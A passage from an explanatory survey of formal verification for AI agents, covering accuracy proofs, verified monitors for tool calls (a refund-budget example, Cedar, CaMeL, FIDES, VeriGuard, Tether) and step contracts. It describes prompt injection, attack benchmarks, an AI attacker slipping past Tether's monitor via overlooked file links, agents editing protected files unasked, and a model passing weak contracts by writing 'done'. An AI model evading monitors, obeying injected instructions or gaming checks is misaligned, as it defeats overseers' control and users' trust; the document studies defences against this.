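The accuracy in these theorems is an average over inputs, so a model with a proven bound of 95% may still fail every time on some inputs. Such a bound is weaker than the capability claims defined at the start, which require success on every input. It is stronger than a test result in one respect, because it leaves no statistical doubt.

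Gross and colleagues proved on paper that C never overstates the model's accuracy, and ran C as an ordinary program. No proof assistant checked either part, and their paper contains no records of the runs. A machine-checked version would require formalizing the theorem in a system like Lean or Rocq and running a verified version of C that accounts for rounding errors. Judging by the projects in the previous section, AI agents could probably do most of this today.

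### Rival explanations and automatic proofs

Two earlier papers gave different explanations of how small networks learn to combine permutations (rearrangements of a list). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle the disagreement, and could not derive a useful accuracy bound from either explanation.

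They then found structure in the weights that both papers had missed, and built an idealized network from it. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealized network and each of the real network's scores is within 2 points of the ideal, the right answer leads by at least 1 point in the real network. For rearrangements of five objects, this method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. However, it was only three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs, and the proofs again ignore rounding errors.

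In all this work, a person had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such a proof automatically. The method relies on a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe what happens in many layers of the first by means of one list of features. The proof compares the real model with this description layer by layer. If the description is off by at most ε before a layer, and the layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K, then the error after the layer is at most

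K·ε + t

where t is the new error that the layer introduces. With K = 2 and t = 0.01, the bound grows to about 41 after 12 layers, although each layer contributes almost nothing. For the 33-million-parameter model in the main experiments, which writes simple children's stories, the method gave informative bounds within a single layer of one type but not for the model as a whole.

Much of it comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. With only the strongest feature kept at each unit, a crosscoder trained to avoid this retained about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

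### What stops these methods from reaching large language models

The most basic obstacle is the growth of worst-case errors, which Gross and colleagues encountered in a one-layer model. They simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was far larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Such errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to explain why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

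Verifiers that calculate bounds have the same trouble. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified single layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and of several newer small models. They proved bounds on how far a layer can differ from the simpler network that researchers use to interpret it, for all inputs in a region around a sentence and its synonyms. They also used AI tools to formalize their supporting proofs in Lean, which Gross and colleagues had not done.

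Verifying a whole model this way requires showing that all possible outputs of each block of layers lie within the region verified for the next block. Ladner and Althoff's regions are still too small for that, for example by a factor of five at the sixth layer of GPT-2. They expect better verifiers, and models trained with verification in mind, to close the gap.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention for a bounded set of changes to a single input, such as that the same parts of the input keep receiving the most attention. Memory is another limit. Standard implementations keep the network's weights and all the coefficients of the straight-line bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) have started to spread them over several in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism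 and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. This will help with larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

Another obstacle is that many desirable properties are false, so better verifiers could not prove them either. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. Newer models are presumably more consistent, but a property is false if there is a single exception in the input region it covers.

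The refund agent adds a difficulty because its learned model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. A decision that takes 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 calls to the model, and a proof would have to follow the possible outputs through all of them. The proof would also need a formal definition of the messages that report a broken kettle. If someone could write that definition as a program, there would be little need for the learned model to recognize those messages.

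## Proofs about the software around the model

A proof about the harness avoids these obstacles by assuming nothing about the learned model. Whatever text the network produces, ordinary code decides whether a tool call follows, and engineers can prove things about ordinary code. *FCP* (2026), which compiles rules for agents into monitoring programs, treats the agent's output as a free input, so its theorems cover every run the agent could produce. For the refund agent with harness H, the claim becomes

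Γ ⊢ ∀M, ∀e ∈ E, ∀x ∈ X: run(⟨M, H⟩, e, x) ⊨ φ

where M stands for any learned model at all. This includes next year's version, a model that picks words at random, and one that a fraudster has talked into paying as much as it can.

### The budget proof, call by call

The harness needs a *monitor*, a program that receives every tool call before it happens and permits or refuses it. The refund monitor keeps a number s, the amount charged to today's budget. When the model asks to refund an amount a, the monitor does the following:

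1. If a is negative or s + a is more than 1000, it refuses and leaves s alone.
2. Otherwise it replaces s with s + a.
3. Only then does it call the payment tool.
4. It keeps the new s whatever the tool answers.

Γ contains the assumption that the tool pays exactly a, once, or pays nothing. Let p be the money that has really left the shop today. The invariant is

p ≤ s ≤ 1000

and the proof is by induction on the number of calls. The earlier induction for the running total already shows that s never exceeds 1000, so only p ≤ s remains. Before the first call, p and s are both 0, and a refusal changes neither. If the monitor permits a request, the new s is s + a and the new p is either p or p + a. Either way, the new p is at most s + a, because p ≤ s and a is not negative. So the invariant still holds after the call, and nothing in the argument depends on why the model made the request.

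The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the monitor charged the budget only after the payment service confirmed, and the service paid $900 but then timed out, s would stay at 0 and the monitor would permit another $900. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language whose monitor charges first, so an attempt counts against the budget even if its outcome is unknown. However, this means failed payments use up the budget too.

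The proof also assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time, as the proofs by Shivakumar and colleagues do. If two requests for $600 arrive together and the monitor tests both before adding either to the total, it permits $1,200.

### Why such proofs cannot show competence

Any φ proved for every model M must hold for a model that never calls a tool. With that model, p and s stay at zero all day, so the agent keeps to its budget but no customer gets any money. "Every valid request leads to a refund" is false in that run as soon as one customer has a valid request, so no proof that covers every M can establish it, however good the shop's actual model is.

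The only way around this is for the harness to do the work itself. For example, it could pass every request that is still open after a day to a human clerk. A proof could then show that every request is either refunded or passed to a clerk, even if the model does nothing useful. Proving that the agent itself pays refunds requires an assumption about the model, such as Wang and colleagues' assumption that each step meets its contract.

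In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tested a version of their monitor that ended the agent's whole task at the first violation. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded, but the agent didn't complete any tasks either.

A harness proof can at least show that the monitor allows the actions the task requires. This needs checking because a more generous policy can block work that a stricter one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files, and the same problem can arise with refunds. Suppose each call uses up the first matching permission on a list, and the list has one refund for order B followed by one refund for order A. The agent can refund A and then B. If an engineer widens the first permission to cover either order, refunding A uses it up, and the remaining permission doesn't cover B. The agent can also now refund A twice.

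Shivakumar and colleagues' remedy is a proof in Lean that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed is still allowed under the new one, given the same tool results. The proof relates the permissions left under the old policy to those left under the new one. Whenever the old permissions cover a call, the new ones must cover it too, and the permissions left after the call must still satisfy the relation. They tested the checks on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that didn't. A certificate means that the change won't block an agent that makes the right calls, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will make them.

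### Schneider's theorem

A more general result explains which policies a monitor can enforce at all. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run separately, because the monitor sees only one run.
- If it forbids an unfinished run, it forbids every continuation of that run too. The system might stop at that point, so the monitor can't count on a later step to put things right.
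- If it forbids a run, it does so after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to step in at some moment.

Together these conditions make the policy a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The first condition rules out the shop's promise that Ana's data never affects Ben's refund, which depends on comparing runs. The second rules out "every valid request eventually leads to a refund", because a run that hasn't reached the refund yet would already be forbidden. The second condition also means that if the policy allows any run, it must allow every beginning of that run, including the one that stops before the first step, so the model that does nothing complies with the policy.

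A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. One is a refund "within five days", because the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the model makes no calls for five days, the monitor has nothing to refuse. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the system's own steps. For example, it can enforce "before the agent's next 100 tool calls" by stopping the agent after the hundredth.

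Some policy languages for agents make it easy to overlook this. *Agentproof* (2026) lets users write a → F b, which means that b must follow a before a happens again, although it looks like "b eventually follows a". With this rule, a shop can prevent its agent from accepting a second return before it has refunded the first. An agent that accepts one return and then does nothing more never breaks the rule. Similarly, *Sapien* (2026) permits a call if the calls so far, plus the new one, are the beginning of an allowed sequence, and the agent may stop at any point in that sequence.

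Another practical benefit of Schneider's result is that several monitors working together enforce all their policies at once. The shop can therefore prove the budget rule and the rule about looking up orders separately, and add a third monitor later without redoing either proof.

### Monitors that change actions

Schneider's monitors can only stop the system. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes later kinds that can suppress actions, insert them, or do both. Those that do both, called *edit automata*, can enforce some liveness properties. Suppose the shop requires every accepted return to lead to a refund. An edit automaton can hold back the acceptance until the model requests the refund, then carry out both. If the model never requests the refund, the acceptance never happens.

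This works only if the model can continue without the result of the action on hold. The earlier limit also still applies, because an agent that accepts no returns satisfies the rule. An edit automaton could insert the missing refund itself, but it would have to work out the right amount, which is the agent's job.

*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes *shields*, which replace a dangerous action with a safe one. A program can compute a shield from a safety property. Researchers use shields in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, to keep the system from doing damage while it learns.

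The computation is similar to the one for the small payment game earlier, but it removes states instead of adding them. It starts with every state except the bad ones and repeatedly removes states from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set, until there are none left to remove. If "double" is the bad state, all the others remain. The only move that leaves the set is "resend" in the state "paid", so the shield replaces it with "close the case".

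Shields are more useful for machines that move than for a refund agent. A monitor can always block a payment in time, but a moving car keeps rolling even if its next command is blocked. A shield therefore has to look ahead and brake while there is still enough road left to stop.

### Cedar

Amazon's Cedar is a language for stating who may do what. It permits a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), companies can route an agent's tool calls through a gateway that checks each one against Cedar policies. They can also write a policy in ordinary language and have it converted to Cedar.

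In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) proved seven properties of a model of Cedar in Lean. The model took 1,673 lines and the proofs took 5,714. One property is that a matching "forbid" rule always takes precedence. Another is that a policy that passes Cedar's type checker never causes a type error when it runs. Proofs about the type checker account for 4,686 of the lines of proof.

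Cedar's proofs cover its design, which is modeled in Lean. Customers run a separate program of 15,693 lines of Rust, which the team tests against the Lean model every day on millions of random inputs. The team found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 through testing. They considered running the Lean code instead of the Rust but decided against it, partly because few programmers know Lean.

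These theorems are about the language, so a shop can still write a bad policy in it. *Cedar* (2024) therefore includes a verified translation of policies into a logic that an SMT solver can always decide. An engineer can use the translation to check, for example, whether a new version of a policy permits any request that the old one denied.

Cedar can't express the refund budget by itself. It evaluates each request separately, and earlier events don't affect its answer (InfoQ, 2026). It can cap a single refund at $100, but for a daily limit, other software has to track the total and supply it to Cedar. AWS has added a language for this purpose, called Dogwood, whose conditions can add up past events. However, according to AWS documentation, the history covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. If the shop starts a new session for each customer, a $1,000 limit applies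 to each customer separately.

### CaMeL and FIDES

A budget limits the damage from a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in data the agent reads, but doesn't prevent one. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to stop these instructions from steering the agent.

CaMeL uses two language models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other processes untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. This design stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of task success "comparatively modest". CaMeL's security rests on its design, not on a machine-checked proof.

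Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels each item of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, including every tool call the model makes after reading that data. A typical policy blocks untrusted calls that would have real consequences.

This policy would block all of the refund agent's refunds, since each one starts with a customer's message. FIDES can avoid this by storing the message in a variable that the main model doesn't see. A separate model then answers a yes-or-no question about the message, such as whether the customer reports damage, and the main model sees only the answer. The refund amount comes from the order database, so a customer who lies may still get a refund but can't choose the amount.

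The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. All of them used GPT-4o, an older model.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

No real attack succeeded with the policy on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without it. The policy also causes a large loss of task success, but some of this is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Better models also lose less task success. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables.

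Costa and colleagues give a pen-and-paper argument that their method guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which means the agent never copies secret data to a place an attacker can see. An attacker might still infer something about the secret from the agent's choice of tools. Noninterference would rule that out, but a monitor could guarantee it only by blocking nearly every visible action after the agent has read a secret. This fits Schneider's theorem, since noninterference compares runs, and a monitor can enforce such a rule only by enforcing a stricter one that doesn't compare them.

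### VeriGuard

VeriGuard verifies one policy at a time. A language model turns a rule in ordinary English into a short Python function that permits or refuses an action, and writes a contract for the function. Nagini, an automated verifier for Python, then proves that the function meets its contract.

When the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments, and no proof covers this step. If that model misreads $400 as $40, the verified function will return the correct decision for $40.

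In the attack benchmark, VeriGuard stopped every attack on all four models that Miculicich and colleagues tried, but its effect on task completion varied by model. With VeriGuard, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 completed 85.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 99.8% with no attacks and no monitor. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 57.1% and 70.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent did slightly better under attack with VeriGuard (63.3%) than with no attacks and no monitor (61.7%).

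The proofs contributed little to these results. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one by one, the attacks stopped succeeding before they added formal verification. Asking a language model whether each action followed the rules also stopped every attack, though the agents then completed fewer tasks. A proof should matter more against attackers who look for unusual inputs, which this benchmark doesn't test.

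### Verified monitors from 2026

The most thorough example so far is a monitor for agents that use a command line. The text of a command reveals little about what the command will do, since it may start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions, and the command's changes take effect only if the monitor permits every action.

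In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report, which makes the report confidential. When the agent repeats the exact upload command, the monitor blocks it.

Sistla and colleagues proved general properties of the policy language, for instance that a refused action leaves the security labels unchanged. They also proved seven invariants of one policy with 24 rules, including that data marked secret never leaves the local network. A language model wrote the proofs, which, like the budget proof, use induction over sequences of any length.

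The translation from system requests to actions has been tested but not proved correct. At first, an AI attacker got past the monitor in 40% of attempts, partly because the translation overlooked some ways of linking files. After two rounds of fixes, the rate was zero.

On two benchmarks of programming and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Most of these interruptions happened because the agent edited a protected file without being asked to. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs.

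These figures probably overstate Tether's performance somewhat, because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks. The 344 attacks also exclude attacks that no monitor of this kind could recognize, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is supposed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, judging 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other requires understanding the content.

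The proofs about Tether and Agenra are closer to the running program than Cedar's, because the Lean definitions in the theorems are also the code that checks each call. Other projects have proved smaller parts. *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory from tampering. Its Lean proofs cover the single-user case and hold for any agent strategy, but they don't cover its protocol between organizations.

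| System | What the machine-checked proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | the design, as a Lean model | the production code |
| CaMeL, FIDES | nothing | the whole system |
| VeriGuard | a single policy function | the model that fills in its arguments |
| Tether | the monitor's code and one policy | the translation of system requests |
| Agenra | the monitor's code | the Python code around it and the tools |
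| PerMIT | an interpreter for one user | the wider protocol and probability bounds |
| FCP | the monitor's registers, as transcribed into Lean | the generated hardware code |

### The Claude Agent SDK

All of these monitors run inside larger harnesses, which can have bugs of their own. Many developers build their harnesses with the Claude Agent SDK, the Anthropic software library that received the 16 fixes mentioned earlier. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the SDK in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. The fixes addressed ordinary bugs and *race conditions*, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Race conditions can break an assumption that monitor proofs rely on, as when the two $600 refunds together exceed the budget.

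The theorems cover only Claude's Lean version of the SDK, which may differ from the original, for example by leaving out what happens after an error. Tolmach and Klaus add that a proof means little unless someone has chosen the right property to prove. For a library like this, a good property would be that no tool call can bypass the monitor, because the budget proof is worthless if one can.

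## Proofs that assume a contract for each step

A proof about the harness alone can't show that customers get their refunds. Also assuming a contract for each call to the learned model makes it possible to prove this without analyzing the network's internals.

### Chaining contracts

The notation {P} c {Q} means that if P is true before step c, Q is true afterward. The contracts of two steps combine as follows:

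if {P} c₁ {Q} and {Q′} c₂ {R}, and Q implies Q′, then {P} c₁; c₂ {R}

Suppose the refund agent works in three steps:

| Step | What must be true before | What is true afterward |
|---|---|---|
| identify | a customer with a valid claim has written | the agent has the right order |
| decide | the agent has the right order | a is the amount the shop owes |
| pay | a is the amount the shop owes, nobody has paid the claim yet, and the budget covers a | the customer has received a exactly once |

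The first two steps fit together, but the proof fails at the third because neither earlier step guarantees that the claim is unpaid or that the budget covers it. The engineer can have the first step search the payment log for the claim, and add to the assumptions Γ that the budget covers it. The second step must keep both facts true, which is easy to prove if it has no access to the payment tool. The engineer can then use the rule to prove that, if every step meets its contract, a customer with a valid claim receives exactly the amount owed, once.

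A model that does nothing violates the first contract, so it doesn't refute this claim. Each contract must also require its step to finish, because in the traditional reading of {P} c {Q}, a step that runs forever satisfies any contract.

If several workflows share the budget, one may spend money that another needs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a theorem that combines guarantees for separate modules into a guarantee for the whole system, but a routine that can't be divided among the modules needs its own proof about the full state.

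*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) sorts the conditions on a model call by how firmly the program enforces them. Some conditions appear only in the prompt, some are checked by ordinary code, and some the call cannot violate. In the refund workflow, code can check that the amount doesn't exceed the price, and the second step can't pay anyone if it has no payment tool. But only the prompt can include the instruction to approve a refund if the customer describes real damage.

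Other conditions are the environment's responsibility. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a policy service must supply valid authorization, and the agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent hasn't broken its contract, but the theorem no longer guarantees a correct refund.

### Agents with readable rules

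If an agent's decisions come from explicit rules, engineers can prove things about those decisions instead of assuming them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) verifies agents whose programs consist of beliefs, goals and plans. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. One of its rules is roughly "if there is nobody in this square and another square is unchecked, go there". A model checker ran the program with every possible combination of sensor readings and proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

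That theorem covers only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot sees a person exactly when one is in its square, it is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving out of the robot's way.

They then added a second robot to lift the rubble. They verified separately that the first robot reports a find and that the second responds to a report. If every message arrives, the two results combine like the contracts in the refund workflow, and the checker doesn't have to explore both programs together. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies a similar method to a robot in a nuclear waste store. Each software component has a contract, and a model checker proves that the decision-making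 component meets its contract.

Jensen's Isabelle proof is about an agent that fetches a block in five actions: go to the room, go to the block, pick it up, go back and put it down. Each action has a rule for when the agent may take it and a contract for its effect. To prove that one situation leads to the next, Jensen shows that every action either preserves the first situation or brings about the second, and that at least one does bring about the second. The proof assumes that every action repeatedly gets a turn, so the second situation must eventually arrive. Five such steps lead from the start to the agent's belief that it has collected the block.

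The two proofs make assumptions about sensors, messages and the effects of actions, but they don't have to assume that the agent decides well, because its decision rules are part of the program. A refund agent could work the same way if customers filled in a form. If customers write free text instead, a learned model has to determine whether they report damage, and the proof has to assume that it does so correctly, just as it would assume that a robot's sensors work. An engineer who uses the model only to read customers' messages, and writes the rest of the agent as rules, therefore has far fewer contracts to assume.

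### Lean4Agent

Most agents built on language models leave the decisions to the model too. Wang and colleagues developed Lean4Agent for these agents. It represents a workflow as a graph of steps, each with a written instruction for the model. Besides the structural layer described earlier, it has a semantic layer that gives each step a contract and checks that the contracts of earlier steps guarantee everything later steps require. A trajectory layer examines the record of a finished run to find the step that broke its contract.

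The semantic layer relies on an assumption called LLMExec: if a step's precondition holds, executing the step can produce a state that satisfies its postcondition. The Lean version says that for every step and every state e,

pre(e) → ∃e′: post(e, e′)

The model doesn't appear in this formula, which guarantees only that a suitable state exists, not that the model reaches it. The axiom also covers steps whose postcondition is impossible, such as 0 = 1. For such a step, the axiom implies that a state with 0 = 1 exists, and from this contradiction Lean can prove any statement. Jensen avoided this problem by first proving that the contracts in the example could be satisfied.

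A better axiom would be that every state the model can reach from e satisfies the postcondition. But the flaw probably didn't affect the published results. In the worked example, the main theorem is only that a checking program returns "true", which Lean confirms by compiling and running that program.

In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 generated the workflows and then wrote a contract for each step, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. Wang and colleagues reviewed the 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows they tested and found 36 errors. Correcting the errors didn't change which workflows passed.

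A bigger weakness is that the conditions require so little. The worked example is a workflow that reproduces a software bug, fixes it and verifies the fix. The fixing step must produce a non-empty text as evidence of the fix, and the verification step requires that text and must produce another. A model that writes "done" both times satisfies these conditions. The Lean proof therefore shows that information can pass from step to step, but it doesn't show that the bug is gone.

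This happened in a test with Django, a web framework. The verification step produced its evidence, so the Lean condition held, but two software tests still failed. The trajectory layer detected this using the test results and a language model judge. An agent then rewrote the instruction, and the next run fixed the bug. Such revisions raised the average success rate on the programming benchmark from 56.9% to 64.4%, though some of that gain may come from getting a second attempt with the test results available.

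### What the tests show

Wang and colleagues compared workflows that passed the semantic check with those that failed it. They used 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench, which tests understanding of AI papers. For each benchmark, they picked three passing and three failing workflows at random and ran them with five models. The table gives the average success rates.

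| Model | SWE-Bench, passed check | SWE-Bench, failed check | ELAIP-Bench, passed check | ELAIP-Bench, failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 50.7% | 37.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 46.0% | 36.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0% | 32.7% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 36.7% |
| Average | 58.3% | 43.5% | 36.6% | 27.5% |

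The passing workflows outscored the failing ones with every model, by an average of 14.8 percentage points for software and 9.1 for papers. But the five models all ran the same six workflows on each benchmark, so their results aren't five independent tests of the check. Even if the check were worthless, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three passing workflows beat all three failing ones. A repetition with workflows written by GPT-5.4 gave a similar gap, 40.7% against 29.0%, so the advantage is probably real.

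It is less clear that chaining contracts produces this advantage. Of 40 workflows for ELAIP-Bench, 21 failed the check, but only 8 still failed without the rules about the workflow as a whole. One of these rules requires the agent to judge all answer options the same way. That is sensible design advice, and much of the check's success may come from such advice.

Repairs give better evidence, because they compare a workflow with a corrected version of itself. One software workflow that failed the check started a new conversation for every step, although its instructions referred to earlier findings. After Wang and colleagues let the steps share a conversation, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the problems instead of 52%, and GLM-5 solved 60% instead of 48%. The check had found a real defect that a language model might have missed. GPT-5.5 rated the passing software workflows 2, 0 and 8, and the failing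 ones 4, 5 and 8.

Workflows that passed the check still failed on 42% of the software problems and 63% of the paper questions. If their contracts had promised correct results and the models had met those contracts, every run would have succeeded.

### Twenty steps at 99%

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) points out that a language model meets a contract only with some probability. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) adds a number β to the contract notation, an upper bound on the probability that the postcondition fails when the precondition holds. When one step follows another, the bound for the two together is β₁ + β₂. If both bounds are 0, this is the ordinary rule for chaining contracts.

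If each of twenty steps fails with probability at most 1%, the workflow fails with probability at most 20%, so it succeeds at least 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, the success rate is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The two figures are further apart for less reliable steps:

| Success rate of each step | Twenty steps, independent failures | Twenty steps, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
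| 99.9% | 98.0% | 98% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 80% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 0% |

To guarantee 99% for the whole workflow by adding the bounds, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

The workflow's success rate is at its minimum of 80% if each step fails for a different 1% of customers, and it is 99% if all twenty steps fail for the same 1%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states the general limits and notes that nobody can tighten them without knowing how the failures are related.

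In the logic of Barthe and colleagues, β applies to every state that satisfies the precondition. If each step succeeds with probability 99% in every such state, it does so whatever happened in the earlier steps, so the probabilities can be multiplied to get 82% without assuming independence. But a test usually measures an average over many states, which guarantees only 80%.

Failures of real agents are often far from independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. This overlap was significantly smaller when the second agent used a different model.

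Such overlap makes the true success rate of a two-step chain higher than the product of the steps' success rates, but it also makes a second agent less likely to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose a refund agent and its reviewer each misjudge 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of claims. With an overlap of 90%, both are wrong on about 9.5%, so the reviewer catches almost none of the refund agent's mistakes.

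### Measuring the steps

The step probabilities have to come from tests. By the rule given at the start, about 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To have that confidence in all twenty steps at once, the shop needs about 600 clean trials of each, or 12,000 in total. Those trials would support a success rate of at least 80% for the workflow, but 14 clean runs of the whole workflow would support the same figure with the same confidence. Contracts are therefore an inefficient way to estimate reliability if the shop can run the whole workflow. They make more sense if it reuses the same steps in many workflows or wants to know which step went wrong.

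The test cases for each step must also resemble what the earlier steps produce, which is easy to overlook under some definitions of a contract. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, a run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption doesn't. Suppose only 5% of the test cases meet a step's assumption, and the step fails on a fifth of those. The step then satisfies its contract in 99% of the tests, but fails 20% of the time when the assumption holds.

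Someone also has to determine whether each postcondition held. Lean or another program can check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in the Lean4Agent workflows. The other 158 need a language model to judge them, and its mistakes introduce errors into the measurement. For the refund agent, a tester would have to know the correct refund for each claim.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that a measured bound holds only for the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents tested. Ordinary bounds also become invalid if a team watches the results and stops testing when they look good, so Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a method that lets the team stop at any time.

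The claim about the whole workflow has the same limits. Lean can confirm that twenty contracts together imply a correct refund, but not that the model meets them.

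## Checking each result instead of the agent

If the shop can check each decision before acting on it, it doesn't have to assume that its model decides well. Suppose each refund comes with a certificate containing the order record, signed by the order database, and the number of the policy clause that applies. If the clause deducts 10% for opened goods and the record shows an opened kettle that cost $40, a short program can calculate the refund as $36 and reject any other amount.

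For a task x, a result y and a certificate w, the checker must satisfy

∀x, y, w: check(x, y, w) = accept → φ(x, y)

Every result that the checker accepts meets the specification. An engineer has to prove this only once, because the proof doesn't depend on the model.

### Satisfiability solvers

Checking results is best developed for SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. A fast solver is a large program with many intricate optimizations, so most users who need certainty check its answers instead of verifying the solver.

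Suppose the shop plans its staff for Saturday. Let c mean that Carla works and d that Dev works.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| c or d | somebody has to open the shop |
| c or not d | Dev is new and can't work without Carla |
| not c or d | Carla needs Dev to drive the van |
| not c or not d | the wage budget covers only one of them |

Without the last clause, the solver finds that both should work. This answer needs no separate certificate, because a checker can substitute the two values and confirm that each clause is true.

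With all four clauses, no plan works, and the solver has to deliver a proof of that. In the simplest common format, a proof is a list of further clauses, each of which follows from the ones before it. Here it needs two lines:

- "c". If c were false, the first clause would make d true and the second would make it false.
- The empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Since c is true, the third clause makes d true and the fourth makes it false.

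To check a line, the checker assumes that the line is false and fills in values that the clauses force, without guessing, until it reaches a contradiction. The checker's correctness proof shows, by induction over the lines, that any values that satisfy the original clauses also satisfy every accepted line. If one of those lines is the empty clause, no such values exist.

Researchers have verified several of these checkers in proof assistants. The proof for one of them, cake_lpr, covers its machine code, so users don't have to trust a compiler. Lean also includes a verified checker, which lets Lean use an ordinary SAT solver for questions about fixed-width integers, such as whether the harness's 32-bit total can wrap around.

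A certificate that no solution exists can be far longer than a certificate that one does. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to find out how far one can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. Such a coloring exists up to 7,824, and a list of the 7,824 colors certifies it. The proof that none exists up to 7,825 took about 200 terabytes. In neural network verification, proofs can likewise be far longer than counterexamples.

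### Success rates with reliable labels

The theorem about the checker holds even for an agent that never delivers anything, so it doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. To measure that, someone has to give the agent many tasks and count the accepted results. The success rate is only an average over the tasks tested, but the pass or fail label on each result is much more reliable than in most tests of AI systems.

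Suppose an agent solves 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a human grader or a language model wrongly accepts 5% of the 900 failures. The agent appears to have solved 145 tasks, and almost a third of these successes are false. A sound checker never accepts an incorrect result, but it rejects correct results that lack a valid certificate, so the share it accepts is a lower bound on the share that is correct.

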